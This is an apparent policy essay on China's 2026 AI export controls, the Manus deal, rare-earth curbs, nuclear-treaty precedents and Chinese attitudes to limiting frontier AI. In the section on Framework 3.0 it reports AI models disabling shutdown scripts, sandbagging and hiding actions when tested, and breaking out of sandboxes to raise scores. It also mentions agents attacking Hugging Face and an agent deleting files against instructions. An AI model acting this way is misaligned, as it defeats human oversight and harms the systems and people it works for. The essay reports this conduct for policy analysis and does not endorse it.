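On 8 July 2026 Reuters, citing anonymous sources in a report carried by The Straits Times, reported that Chinese officials had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. The talks covered both open-weight and closed models, though any limits might apply only to future models. Officials also considered treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund start-ups. In May, legal experts at a roundtable had proposed barring the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keeping them inside China. A journal of China's Supreme People's Court published a summary, so the idea already had some official standing.

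The talks very probably contributed to a draft addition to China's list of controlled technologies, which the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October. Exporters may not sell some items on the list abroad and need a licence for the others. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six proposed bans and seventeen proposed licence requirements among those 23.

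A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its trained parameters, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure.

ChinaTalk estimates that no released Chinese model had used that much computation by October, while four had passed two trillion parameters. The ranking condition could apply to many more models, because its measures include training efficiency and how often people use a model, and because the draft does not name a ranking body.

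The draft is milder on open weights than the July talks suggested. Technology that is already public stays outside the controls. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, which, according to the commerce ministry's published answers, let a company export almost as soon as it reports the release. Foreigners could also keep using controlled models through apps and programming interfaces, because the developer would not be transferring the model itself.

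Private transfers would be harder. A Chinese developer would need a licence to let an Indian bank run an unpublished model on the bank's own servers, if the model met one of the conditions. But the developer could freely sell the bank access over the internet, and could get an automatic licence to run the model on the developer's own cloud abroad. The draft therefore pushes foreign customers towards services that a Chinese company controls and away from having their own copies, which no government could switch off.

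Indian businesses that use Chinese models could face uncertainty over future releases, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). India would also miss out on the "more convenience and support" that the ministry promises for technology exports that WAICO members need for joint training, sharing and rule-making. China has invited others to join WAICO, so the group is not closed, but giving its members easier access is uncomfortably close to what the Initiative opposes.

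The proposal was still a draft in late November. Public comments closed on 15 November, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 20 November, describes the scope as unsettled. One part has applied since 16 October: companies must register with the ministry before they sell the listed technologies abroad, license them to foreigners or give a foreign owner control of them. On 22 October an account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. These two cases are encouraging, but registering is easier than getting a licence, and Beijing had good reason to publicize cases that went smoothly.

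Developers have also made their models less useful to hackers. The Business Times reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models. Alibaba removed some relevant material from Qwen4-Max's training data, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. The draft would ban the export of AI that generates certain kinds of malicious code, so the companies may have been preparing for it. Whatever their motive, this is the sort of caution the Initiative recommends, and it is hard to call that a betrayal of openness.

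### Foreign ownership

Manus makes an AI agent that can research markets, write code and analyse data. Its founders started in China and moved the company to Singapore, and Meta bought it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the deal. The order followed an investigation into export controls and technology transfer, according to *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026).

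By June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August Manus announced that it would be independent again and warned that some users might lose data, as ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reported. Even the state-run China Daily called the split "a rare unwinding" in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

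Beijing told Meta, an American company, to give up Manus, a Singaporean one. It claimed authority over the deal because engineers in Beijing and Wuhan had built the product, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. When the United States claims similar authority over chips made with American technology, Chinese officials call it "long-arm jurisdiction". Duncan Clark, chairman of the consultancy BDA China, said founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China".

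China can point out that many governments review foreign takeovers, sometimes after the sale. In 2019 the US government made Kunlun, a Chinese company, agree to sell the dating app Grindr, which it already owned. But Grindr was an American company that held the private data of many American users. In the Manus case, the worry was that technology would leave China, so the intervention was closer to an export control than to a defence against foreign spying.

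The Manus order also became a model for wider rules. In early June Beijing tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. The October registration requirement covers any transfer of the listed technologies to a foreign owner, which ChinaTalk says effectively codifies the Manus case. According to a headline in The Straits Times, China has also extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private companies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang had named restrictions on talent exchange among the obstacles to AI development.

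### Rare earths and other minerals

Manufacturers need rare earths, a group of 17 metals, for electric cars, wind turbines and missile guidance. China dominates the processing of the heavier ones, which gives it a position somewhat like America's in AI chips. The table lists China's main recent controls.

| Start | Control | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027; ordinary licences and a ban on military buyers remain |
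| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | Not covered by the suspensions |
| October 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths, battery materials and industrial diamonds | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The October 2025 controls went furthest. A company outside China would have needed Beijing's permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025), a Romanian report, adds that the restrictions applied to all countries. A Brazilian factory selling motors to Argentina might have needed a Chinese licence, although neither country was involved in the dispute. These rules would have let Beijing disrupt many supply chains, although the Initiative opposes such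 disruption.

Beijing suspended the October controls in November 2025, after Xi and Trump met in South Korea. In return, Washington delayed a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that a year later Beijing extended the pause by only two months. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that the new expiry date, 10 January 2027, is also the day the trade truce ends. Importers have had some relief, but they still face the threat of the controls.

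### Retaliation or ordinary security practice?

Chinese officials and commentators defend such controls either as responses to American ones or as normal security policy, and each defence fits some of the measures.

A measure taken in retaliation for American controls should affect mainly the United States, and should end if Washington backs down. China's mineral ban of December 2024 roughly fits, because it singled out American buyers and came soon after Washington widened its chip rules. A security measure should apply wherever the danger exists, and a government shouldn't trade it away for lower tariffs. China's draft controls on AI come closer to this. The commerce ministry says that they target no particular country and follow international practice. They do borrow their limit of 10^26 operations from the United States, where President Biden used it in a 2023 order and again in the abandoned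 Diffusion Rule.

The rare-earth rules of October 2025 fit neither defence. Beijing applied them to every country, then suspended them for all because of a bargain with the United States. Either the security danger was smaller than Beijing had claimed, or Beijing was willing to accept it in exchange for American concessions.

In its October answers, the ministry appealed to international practice, writing that all major economies control exports in these fields to some degree. If so, such controls are not wrong in themselves, and Beijing can object only that the American ones go too far or lack a good reason.

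### One test for both governments

That objection suggests a fair way to compare the two governments. For each measure, the table shows whether the security reason fits the measure's scope and whether the government behind it accepts the same reasoning from the other side.

| Measure | Does the reason fit the scope? | Accepted from the other side? |
|---|---|---|
| American limits on advanced chips for China | Partly: the chips have military uses, but the limits also stop many civilian buyers | No: Washington fought China's rare-earth limits, though weapons need those metals |
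| American order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Partly: the danger was plausible, but the order covered every foreigner | Not yet clear |
| Chinese draft ban on AI that writes malicious code | Yes | It should be: the same fear led Washington to restrict Mythos |
| Chinese draft licences for leading models | Partly: a powerful model may be dangerous, but a popular one need not be | No: Beijing says that Washington overstretches national security |
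| Chinese order on Manus | Poorly: foreigners could already use the product | No: Beijing rejects American claims over technology abroad |
| Chinese rare-earth rules, October 2025 | Poorly: they reached tiny amounts in civilian goods worldwide | No: Beijing rejects similar reach in American chip rules |

Neither China nor the United States consistently meets the standard it sets for others. Trump answered China's October 2025 export rules by threatening a 100% tariff and a ban on critical software, which showed little respect for another country's security controls. Washington also used one of its own export rules as a bargaining chip in the deal that followed. Both governments' restrictions are easiest to justify when they target a specific ability, such as automated hacking, that would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

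China is also expanding its own technology controls. The October draft would restrict exports of 12 solar technologies, a step the commerce ministry justifies by pointing to the use of solar power in spacecraft, defence and unmanned equipment. One of the 12 is the engineering for polysilicon plants that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year on a single line, but plants on that scale mostly supply ordinary solar panels. The word "overstretching" fits the ministry's justification as well as it fit Jake Sullivan's similar claim about clean energy in 2022. In the ministry's favour, the controls would not cover products made with these technologies. Poorer countries could still buy Chinese panels, though they would find it harder to learn to make their own.

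According to Akin, the draft would require licences for some highly accurate detectors of AI fakes and ban the export of others. There is a security argument for this, since a forger who could study a detector might learn to fool it. But other countries need such tools to protect themselves, and the Initiative says that people should be able to review and trace AI technologies.

On 30 November the ministry announced another set of controls. From 29 December exporters will need licences for many larger robots, their joints and the software that trains and runs them, according to UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026). The United States had banned foreign humanoid robots in July. Both governments cited national security, but they were also protecting an industry they want to lead.

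### What survives of the openness claim

The claim about open models is still mostly accurate. Chinese companies have published strong models, people around the world have copies, and neither government can recall them. The draft doesn't restrict technology that is already published and makes new open releases easy, so Beijing seems to want open models to continue. Beijing has not kept the Initiative's broad promise, which had no security exception. But the 2025 Action Plan had already limited open exchange to "non-sensitive" technology, and the draft largely spells out what that might mean.

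China's claim to help developing countries is partly true. It has trained people, and its free models have probably helped developers in poorer countries more than its courses have. But it has not shown that it will give those countries the means to develop advanced AI on their own, and its draft would require a licence for some of those means.

China's actions contradict its claim to keep geopolitics out of AI. ECNS's *The Global South deserves a say in AI governance* (2026), a state-media article, said on 20 July that China refuses to treat AI as a geopolitical issue and insists that safety must not become "a pretext for decoupling". Twelve days earlier, Reuters had reported the talks on restricting Chinese models, and Beijing had already ordered Meta to give up Manus. China's support for open supply chains mostly amounts to opposing American restrictions while keeping the power to impose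 its own.

Even the claim about models may weaken as models grow. Alibaba said in September that it would develop models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and ChinaTalk expects the next releases from several other companies to exceed two trillion. Unless the ministry raises the limit, as it says it may when technology becomes outdated, most new Chinese flagship models will need its permission to leave the country. Open releases would need permission too, although the ministry is supposed to grant it automatically.

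## Would Beijing accept restraint on equal terms?

If Beijing objects only to unequal rules, it should be open to a limit on frontier AI that applies to everyone. No Chinese official appears to have proposed one. Officials do support human control, testing, rules for AI agents and an accident-reporting channel with Washington, but all of these let development continue. China's record on nuclear treaties is a little more encouraging, although Beijing accepted limits only after it had built the weapons it wanted.

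### From rejecting one test ban to signing another

China made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons in 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had just negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In a statement on 31 July, the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It said the three powers wanted to consolidate their nuclear monopoly and stop threatened countries, including China, from strengthening their defences.

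The treaty set the same rule for everyone but left underground testing legal. The United States and the Soviet Union had each exploded hundreds of devices and could continue testing underground. China had exploded none, and starting underground would have been harder. The equal rule therefore held the newcomer back more, as an equal cap on AI training might today.

The same 1963 statement made a much stricter proposal, that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons and that the world's heads of government meet to arrange it. No nuclear power was likely to agree, so Beijing risked very little by making the offer. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980 and never signed the treaty. A Chinese proposal for sweeping and equal restraint on AI would therefore be weak evidence of willingness unless it came with a step that Beijing could take at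 once.

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in March 1992, after years of condemning it as discriminatory. The treaty was as unequal as before, but its terms favoured China. It recognizes as nuclear powers only the states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and China had qualified since the treaty opened for signature in 1968.

Outside pressure on China had grown by then. Western governments had shunned Beijing after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and Washington imposed sanctions over Chinese missile sales in 1991. That June, France announced that it would join the NPT, which would have left China as the only recognized nuclear power outside the treaty. Two months later, China announced that it would join too.

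The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the best evidence that Beijing can accept an equal limit while it is behind. China helped negotiate the treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, and signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. China had by then carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so the ban preserved a large American lead in test data.

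But China had kept testing during the negotiations and carried out its last announced test that July. Japan had frozen most of its grant aid to China in protest, and many developing countries wanted a ban. Beijing had also bargained hard over inspections. Under the final text, at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an on-site inspection. Chinese negotiators would probably want a similarly high threshold for inspecting data centres.

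Neither China nor the United States has ratified the 1996 treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999. It cannot enter into force until both countries and several others ratify it. China says it has kept to its testing moratorium, though American officials have voiced suspicions about activity at its test site.

Beijing has been less willing to limit its nuclear arsenal. In August 2025 the foreign ministry said it was neither reasonable nor realistic to ask China to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia. It argues that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. China had roughly 600 warheads at the time, while the other two had more than 5,000 each, counting retired ones. The equivalent position on AI would be that American companies should stop until Chinese ones catch up, which Washington would not accept.

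### The 2021 resolution on peaceful uses

China was still making the complaint in December 2021, despite its rise. Its resolution at the UN General Assembly urged states to remove restrictions on peaceful technology that conflict with their treaty obligations, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The Assembly adopted it by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Well under half of the UN's 193 members voted for it, even though the subject suits developing countries.

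Western governments saw the resolution as a challenge to the export-control groups, in which supplier states coordinate what they will sell. China is outside most of them, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods. It applied to join the missile technology group in 2004, but the members did not admit it. That same year it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports to most countries outside the NPT, so Beijing can evidently accept an export-control group that includes China.

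| Year | What China did | Had the terms become fairer? | China's own capability | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Rejected the partial test ban | No: others wrote it and could still test underground | No bomb yet | Limited: Beijing had broken with Moscow and had no UN seat |
| 1992 | Joined the NPT | No: the text dated from 1968 | Established arsenal | Strong |
| 1996 | Signed the full test ban | Yes: the ban covered all tests and China helped write it | Test series finished | Strong |
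| 2021 | Challenged export-control groups | Not much: China was still outside most of them | Major technological power | American controls were growing |

China's own capability explains these decisions best. Both times it accepted a limit, it already had what the limit would stop others from getting. Outside pressure probably affected the timing. Fairer terms may have mattered in 1996, but they cannot explain the 1992 decision. Four cases are too few to separate the causes, especially because a stronger China could also demand better terms.

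### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, the Chinese scholars Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) identify two mistakes in comparing AI with nuclear weapons. One is to stress that both technologies are disruptive while overlooking how differently they work and affect security. The other is to treat the United States and China as if they were the Cold War superpowers, which oversimplifies the world and ignores everyone else. The second mistake would cause problems in a halt, because a rule written by two governments would also have to bind companies and countries that had no say in it.

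There is also no natural point at which a country has enough AI. By 1996 Chinese weapons designers had tested the warheads they needed, but an AI developer that matches today's best model still wants the next one and can earn money from it. If Beijing will accept a limit only once China has enough AI, it may never accept one.

On the other hand, ChinaTalk estimates that China is only months behind the leader in AI, which is much closer than it was in nuclear weapons. If Beijing needs rough parity before it will negotiate, it could be ready within a few years, and tighter American controls would delay that.

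A cap on AI training would also be harder to verify than the nuclear test ban. Seismometers in other countries can detect all but the smallest underground explosions, but a training run looks like any other use of a large data centre from the outside. China signed the test ban knowing that much of the monitoring would take place beyond its borders, whereas a cap on AI training would probably need inspectors or monitoring devices inside Chinese facilities.

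### What Framework 3.0 says about losing control

China's most detailed official text on AI dangers is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The committee published it on 14 September, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and had issued earlier versions in 2024 and 2025. Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown appeared only two days earlier, so the framework was almost certainly not a reply to it.

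The preface warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. The Chinese text describes a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势) that has already appeared, and urges vigilance about whether AI's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) gives a softer summary, that AI "may" show such a trend, but in the original only the loss of control is uncertain. Amodei had given much the same reason for slowing down.

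A boxed section gives examples from industry reports. Some models disabled scripts meant to shut them down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of isolated environments and into real systems. The framework names no company, but the last example resembles the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

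Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control, and worry about misuse of open models, in the 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. That version also mentioned AI self-awareness and recommended kill switches, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Premier Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June 2026 that there could be "serious consequences" if governance failed to keep pace, as reported in The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. In July, Xi Jinping called for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026).

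### Does the framework limit development?

The framework's principles set no ceiling on capability or training scale, and the headings of its countermeasures do not suggest one. The opening principle makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). The principles also call for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under supervision, with some room for mistakes. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a senior researcher at a state institute called this tolerance for error a strength of the Chinese approach.

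A Chinese official could cite a few clauses in the framework to justify a stricter limit. The framework calls for prompt measures against risks to human survival and for research into agreed rules on catastrophic risks. It also repeats the Initiative's demand that AI always remain under human control. But it does not specify what the measures would be or when a developer would have to stop.

The framework also sorts risks by use, level of intelligence and scale. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels in the 2025 version, from low to "extremely serious", and OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 also has five. Officials present this grading as a way to choose suitable precautions, but it could limit development if regulators banned building systems at the top level.

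The framework is guidance that companies do not have to follow, but regulators can use it as a standard when supervising them, according to Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law in an interview with the state broadcaster, reprinted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Such guidance can strongly influence companies in China, since few want to explain to a regulator why they ignored it.

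Beijing could set a numerical limit on training scale if it wanted to. Its draft export controls of October 2026 already use training scale as one factor in deciding which models need an export licence, but Chinese officials have not used it to restrict which models companies may build.

The framework also classifies American policy as a danger. Its list of risks to computing infrastructure includes "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to create development barriers and "maliciously" cut off the AI supply chain. This wording closely follows the Chinese text of the 2023 Initiative but adds an explicit mention of export controls. According to OhmyNews, an appendix on trustworthy AI adds respect for national sovereignty and a right not to have to take sides. Chinese negotiators could cite the framework to put chip controls on the agenda of any AI safety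 talks, and Washington would probably see that as a change of subject.

### Binding rules for agents

China's stricter rules cover how AI systems behave in use. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. China has also started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first in the world.

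The framework's appendix on agents shows how this might work in practice. OhmyNews compares it to personnel management. Each agent would have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person would have to approve risky actions. When the owner retired an agent, its credentials would be revoked. A developer could do all of this and still train a much more capable model next year.

China also has some control over what companies release. Since 2023, developers of many public chatbots and similar services have had to pass a security assessment and register before launch. In April 2026 the government issued trial measures on ethics review for AI. *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management* (Zeng, 2026) presents these measures as a way to put "AI for Good" into practice. An ethics committee that could refuse a project would be a real constraint, but regulators have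 not used these procedures to set a general limit on frontier AI.

Beijing's system relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report. Beijing has not copied Amodei's idea of placing independent evaluators inside companies. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on how to frame and rank them. If so, the two governments could agree on a list of dangerous behaviours more easily than on who should check for them.

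### The dialogue after the Shenzhen summit

Xi and President Trump agreed in Washington in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI risks and set up a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. Axios reported that the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese side called it the China–US AI Dialogue in its statement. The next exchange was due by November.

There was little sign of progress by December. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, describes the status of both arrangements as unclear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at November's APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, though they may have talked privately or officials may have met at a lower level. New American controls on rented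 chips had also taken effect that week, which probably made progress harder.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi had a good opportunity to set out an offer in October, when he gave the keynote speech at the Global Governance Forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. AI was a major topic at the forum. According to Global Times' *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (2026), participants repeatedly discussed practical uses, safety, risks and fair access. Its account of the discussions doesn't include a proposal to limit frontier models.

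An incident channel would not directly restrain anyone, but it would test whether the governments can share uncomfortable information. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said in December that the two sides should first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Chinese writing also lacks an established definition of AI "loss of control", according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. The paper distinguishes between a system no longer following its rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to manage the system.

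The difference affects what each government would have to report. Suppose an agent deletes a company's files against instructions, and an engineer shuts it down a minute later. The agent broke its rules, but people could still manage it. If Beijing counted such cases and Washington didn't, each would think the other was hiding accidents or exaggerating them. Thorbecke also suggests giving companies and researchers direct channels for sharing safety information. These might work faster, but they would be legally awkward for companies that accuse each other of theft.

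### Gao Wen's distinction

Several prominent Chinese specialists discussed the slowdown in December 2026 at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Free Press Journal's headline calls them "Chinese leaders", which overstates their authority. Gao Wen, for example, directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, so officials probably listen to him, but he does not speak for the government.

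Gao said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. But he did want restrictions on systems that could go beyond the limits of their design or change their own goals, and only on those, according to the Russian news site SIA, citing the news agency TASS.

This distinction has some merit. A very large model that only predicts the weather may be harmless, while a smaller agent with access to a bank's computers could do great damage if it began pursuing a goal nobody gave it. A cap on training scale would stop the weather model and might allow the agent. Gao's rule would target the dangerous behaviour directly and let poorer countries keep developing useful AI.

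It is hard to know which systems Gao's rule covers. Developers train a large model and then test how it behaves, rather than coding its goals directly, so they find out that a system falls under the rule only after it exists. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the session, warned that even a frontier model's own developer may be unable to predict when it will break through its limits. His warning is more serious because the framework gives examples of models that hid their abilities during tests.

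Under a strict version of Gao's rule, a regulator could demand proof of control before each larger training run. Companies would have to wait whenever they lacked that proof, so the rule would slow progress after all. A loose version would let developers go ahead until something went wrong. The choice between the two matters more than Gao's slogan about development, but his reported remarks do not make clear which he meant.

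His rule also overlaps with what Amodei now wants. Amodei's second essay, in November, included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement among its principles for legislation. Both men would presumably want to stop an AI system that changed its successor's goals without anyone's approval. They would disagree about a company that deliberately used AI to build better AI and checked each step, because that would still be within the system's design. This disagreement is practical, since the forum's panellists agreed that the industry already faces recursive self-improvement.

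### Other Chinese specialists

In Free Press Journal's paraphrase, Gong Ke wanted evidence and market forces, not "powerful figures with vested interests", to set the pace of AI. Market forces are an odd safeguard against vested interests, because companies have them too. Gong also compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. The comparison also supports the case for restraint, because an airline cannot fly passengers on a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it.

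Some eminent Chinese scientists have gone much further than Gao or Gong. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu.

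Both men had also supported a March 2024 statement, made in Beijing by Chinese and Western scientists, proposing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That red line is close to Gao's but easier to check, since an inspector could ask who approved each step.

Xi sent Yao a friendly letter in 2024 about his work at Tsinghua, so Yao is hardly a dissident. His signature shows that a respected scientist in China can publicly support a conditional ban, but not that any official agrees. The 2025 statement also has no training limit, inspectors or penalties, so signing it committed no one to a particular treaty.

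Other specialists want safer methods of development. Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026) reports that Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of a Chinese AI safety company, considers it increasingly inadequate to fix weaknesses after a system is finished. He Jifeng, a computer scientist, recommended formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets its specification. Researchers cannot yet prove much about a large model's behaviour this way. A government that took the advice literally would therefore have to wait a long time for its next frontier system, though neither man is reported to have proposed such a delay.

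China's economic plans leave some room for a limit on AI capabilities. Gong said in January 2026 that the government's AI Plus programme emphasizes spreading AI through the economy over building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. According to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), the programme aims for 70% use of AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Existing models could do much of that, so a cap somewhat above their current capabilities would hinder the programme fairly little. It would hinder Alibaba and other developers of larger models more, and Beijing would have to give up hope of overtaking the United States.

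ECNS takes a harder line in its commentary on the Global South, calling for governance that starts "from development, not restriction" because most developing countries see AI as more an opportunity than a danger. That fairly describes what many governments have asked for, but Beijing could use the same argument against an equal cap as easily as against American chip controls.

### Which limits have Chinese support

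The clearest example of equal restraint on AI is the agreement between Xi and President Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was the same for both countries and required no inspections. It was also easy to make, because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

Whether Beijing would accept limits on other military AI is less certain. The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025) reports that experts at a Hong Kong forum in November 2025, including Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, thought such limits could help China and the United States work together. The Initiative calls for major countries to be prudent about military AI. But China did not endorse the non-binding blueprint on military AI that about 60 countries supported in Seoul in September 2024.

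| Form of restraint | Support from the Chinese government | Support from Chinese specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear launch decisions | Agreed with the United States in 2024 | Uncontroversial |
| Limits on other military AI | General calls for prudence | Sun and others see common ground |
| Safety rules for AI agents | Policy in force; mandatory standard in preparation | Strong |
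| Reporting AI incidents | Agreed with Washington, but not visibly working | Gong wants it to be mandatory |
| Limits on systems that change their own goals | Warnings, but no specific ban | Gao supports them |
| Ban on superintelligence until it is safe | None visible | Yao and Zhang signed a call for one |
| Slower frontier development | None visible | Gao and Gong oppose a general slowdown |
| Cap on training scale | None visible for development; proposed for export licences | No prominent supporter |
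| Foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres | None visible | No prominent supporter |

Beijing's support is strongest for measures each government can carry out at home, and disappears when a foreign inspector would have to confirm that a Chinese company had stopped development. Trump had also rejected a slowdown, and no government is known to have offered Beijing an equal cap, so Chinese officials have never had to refuse one. They could have proposed one themselves, most obviously when they founded WAICO and invited Washington to join.
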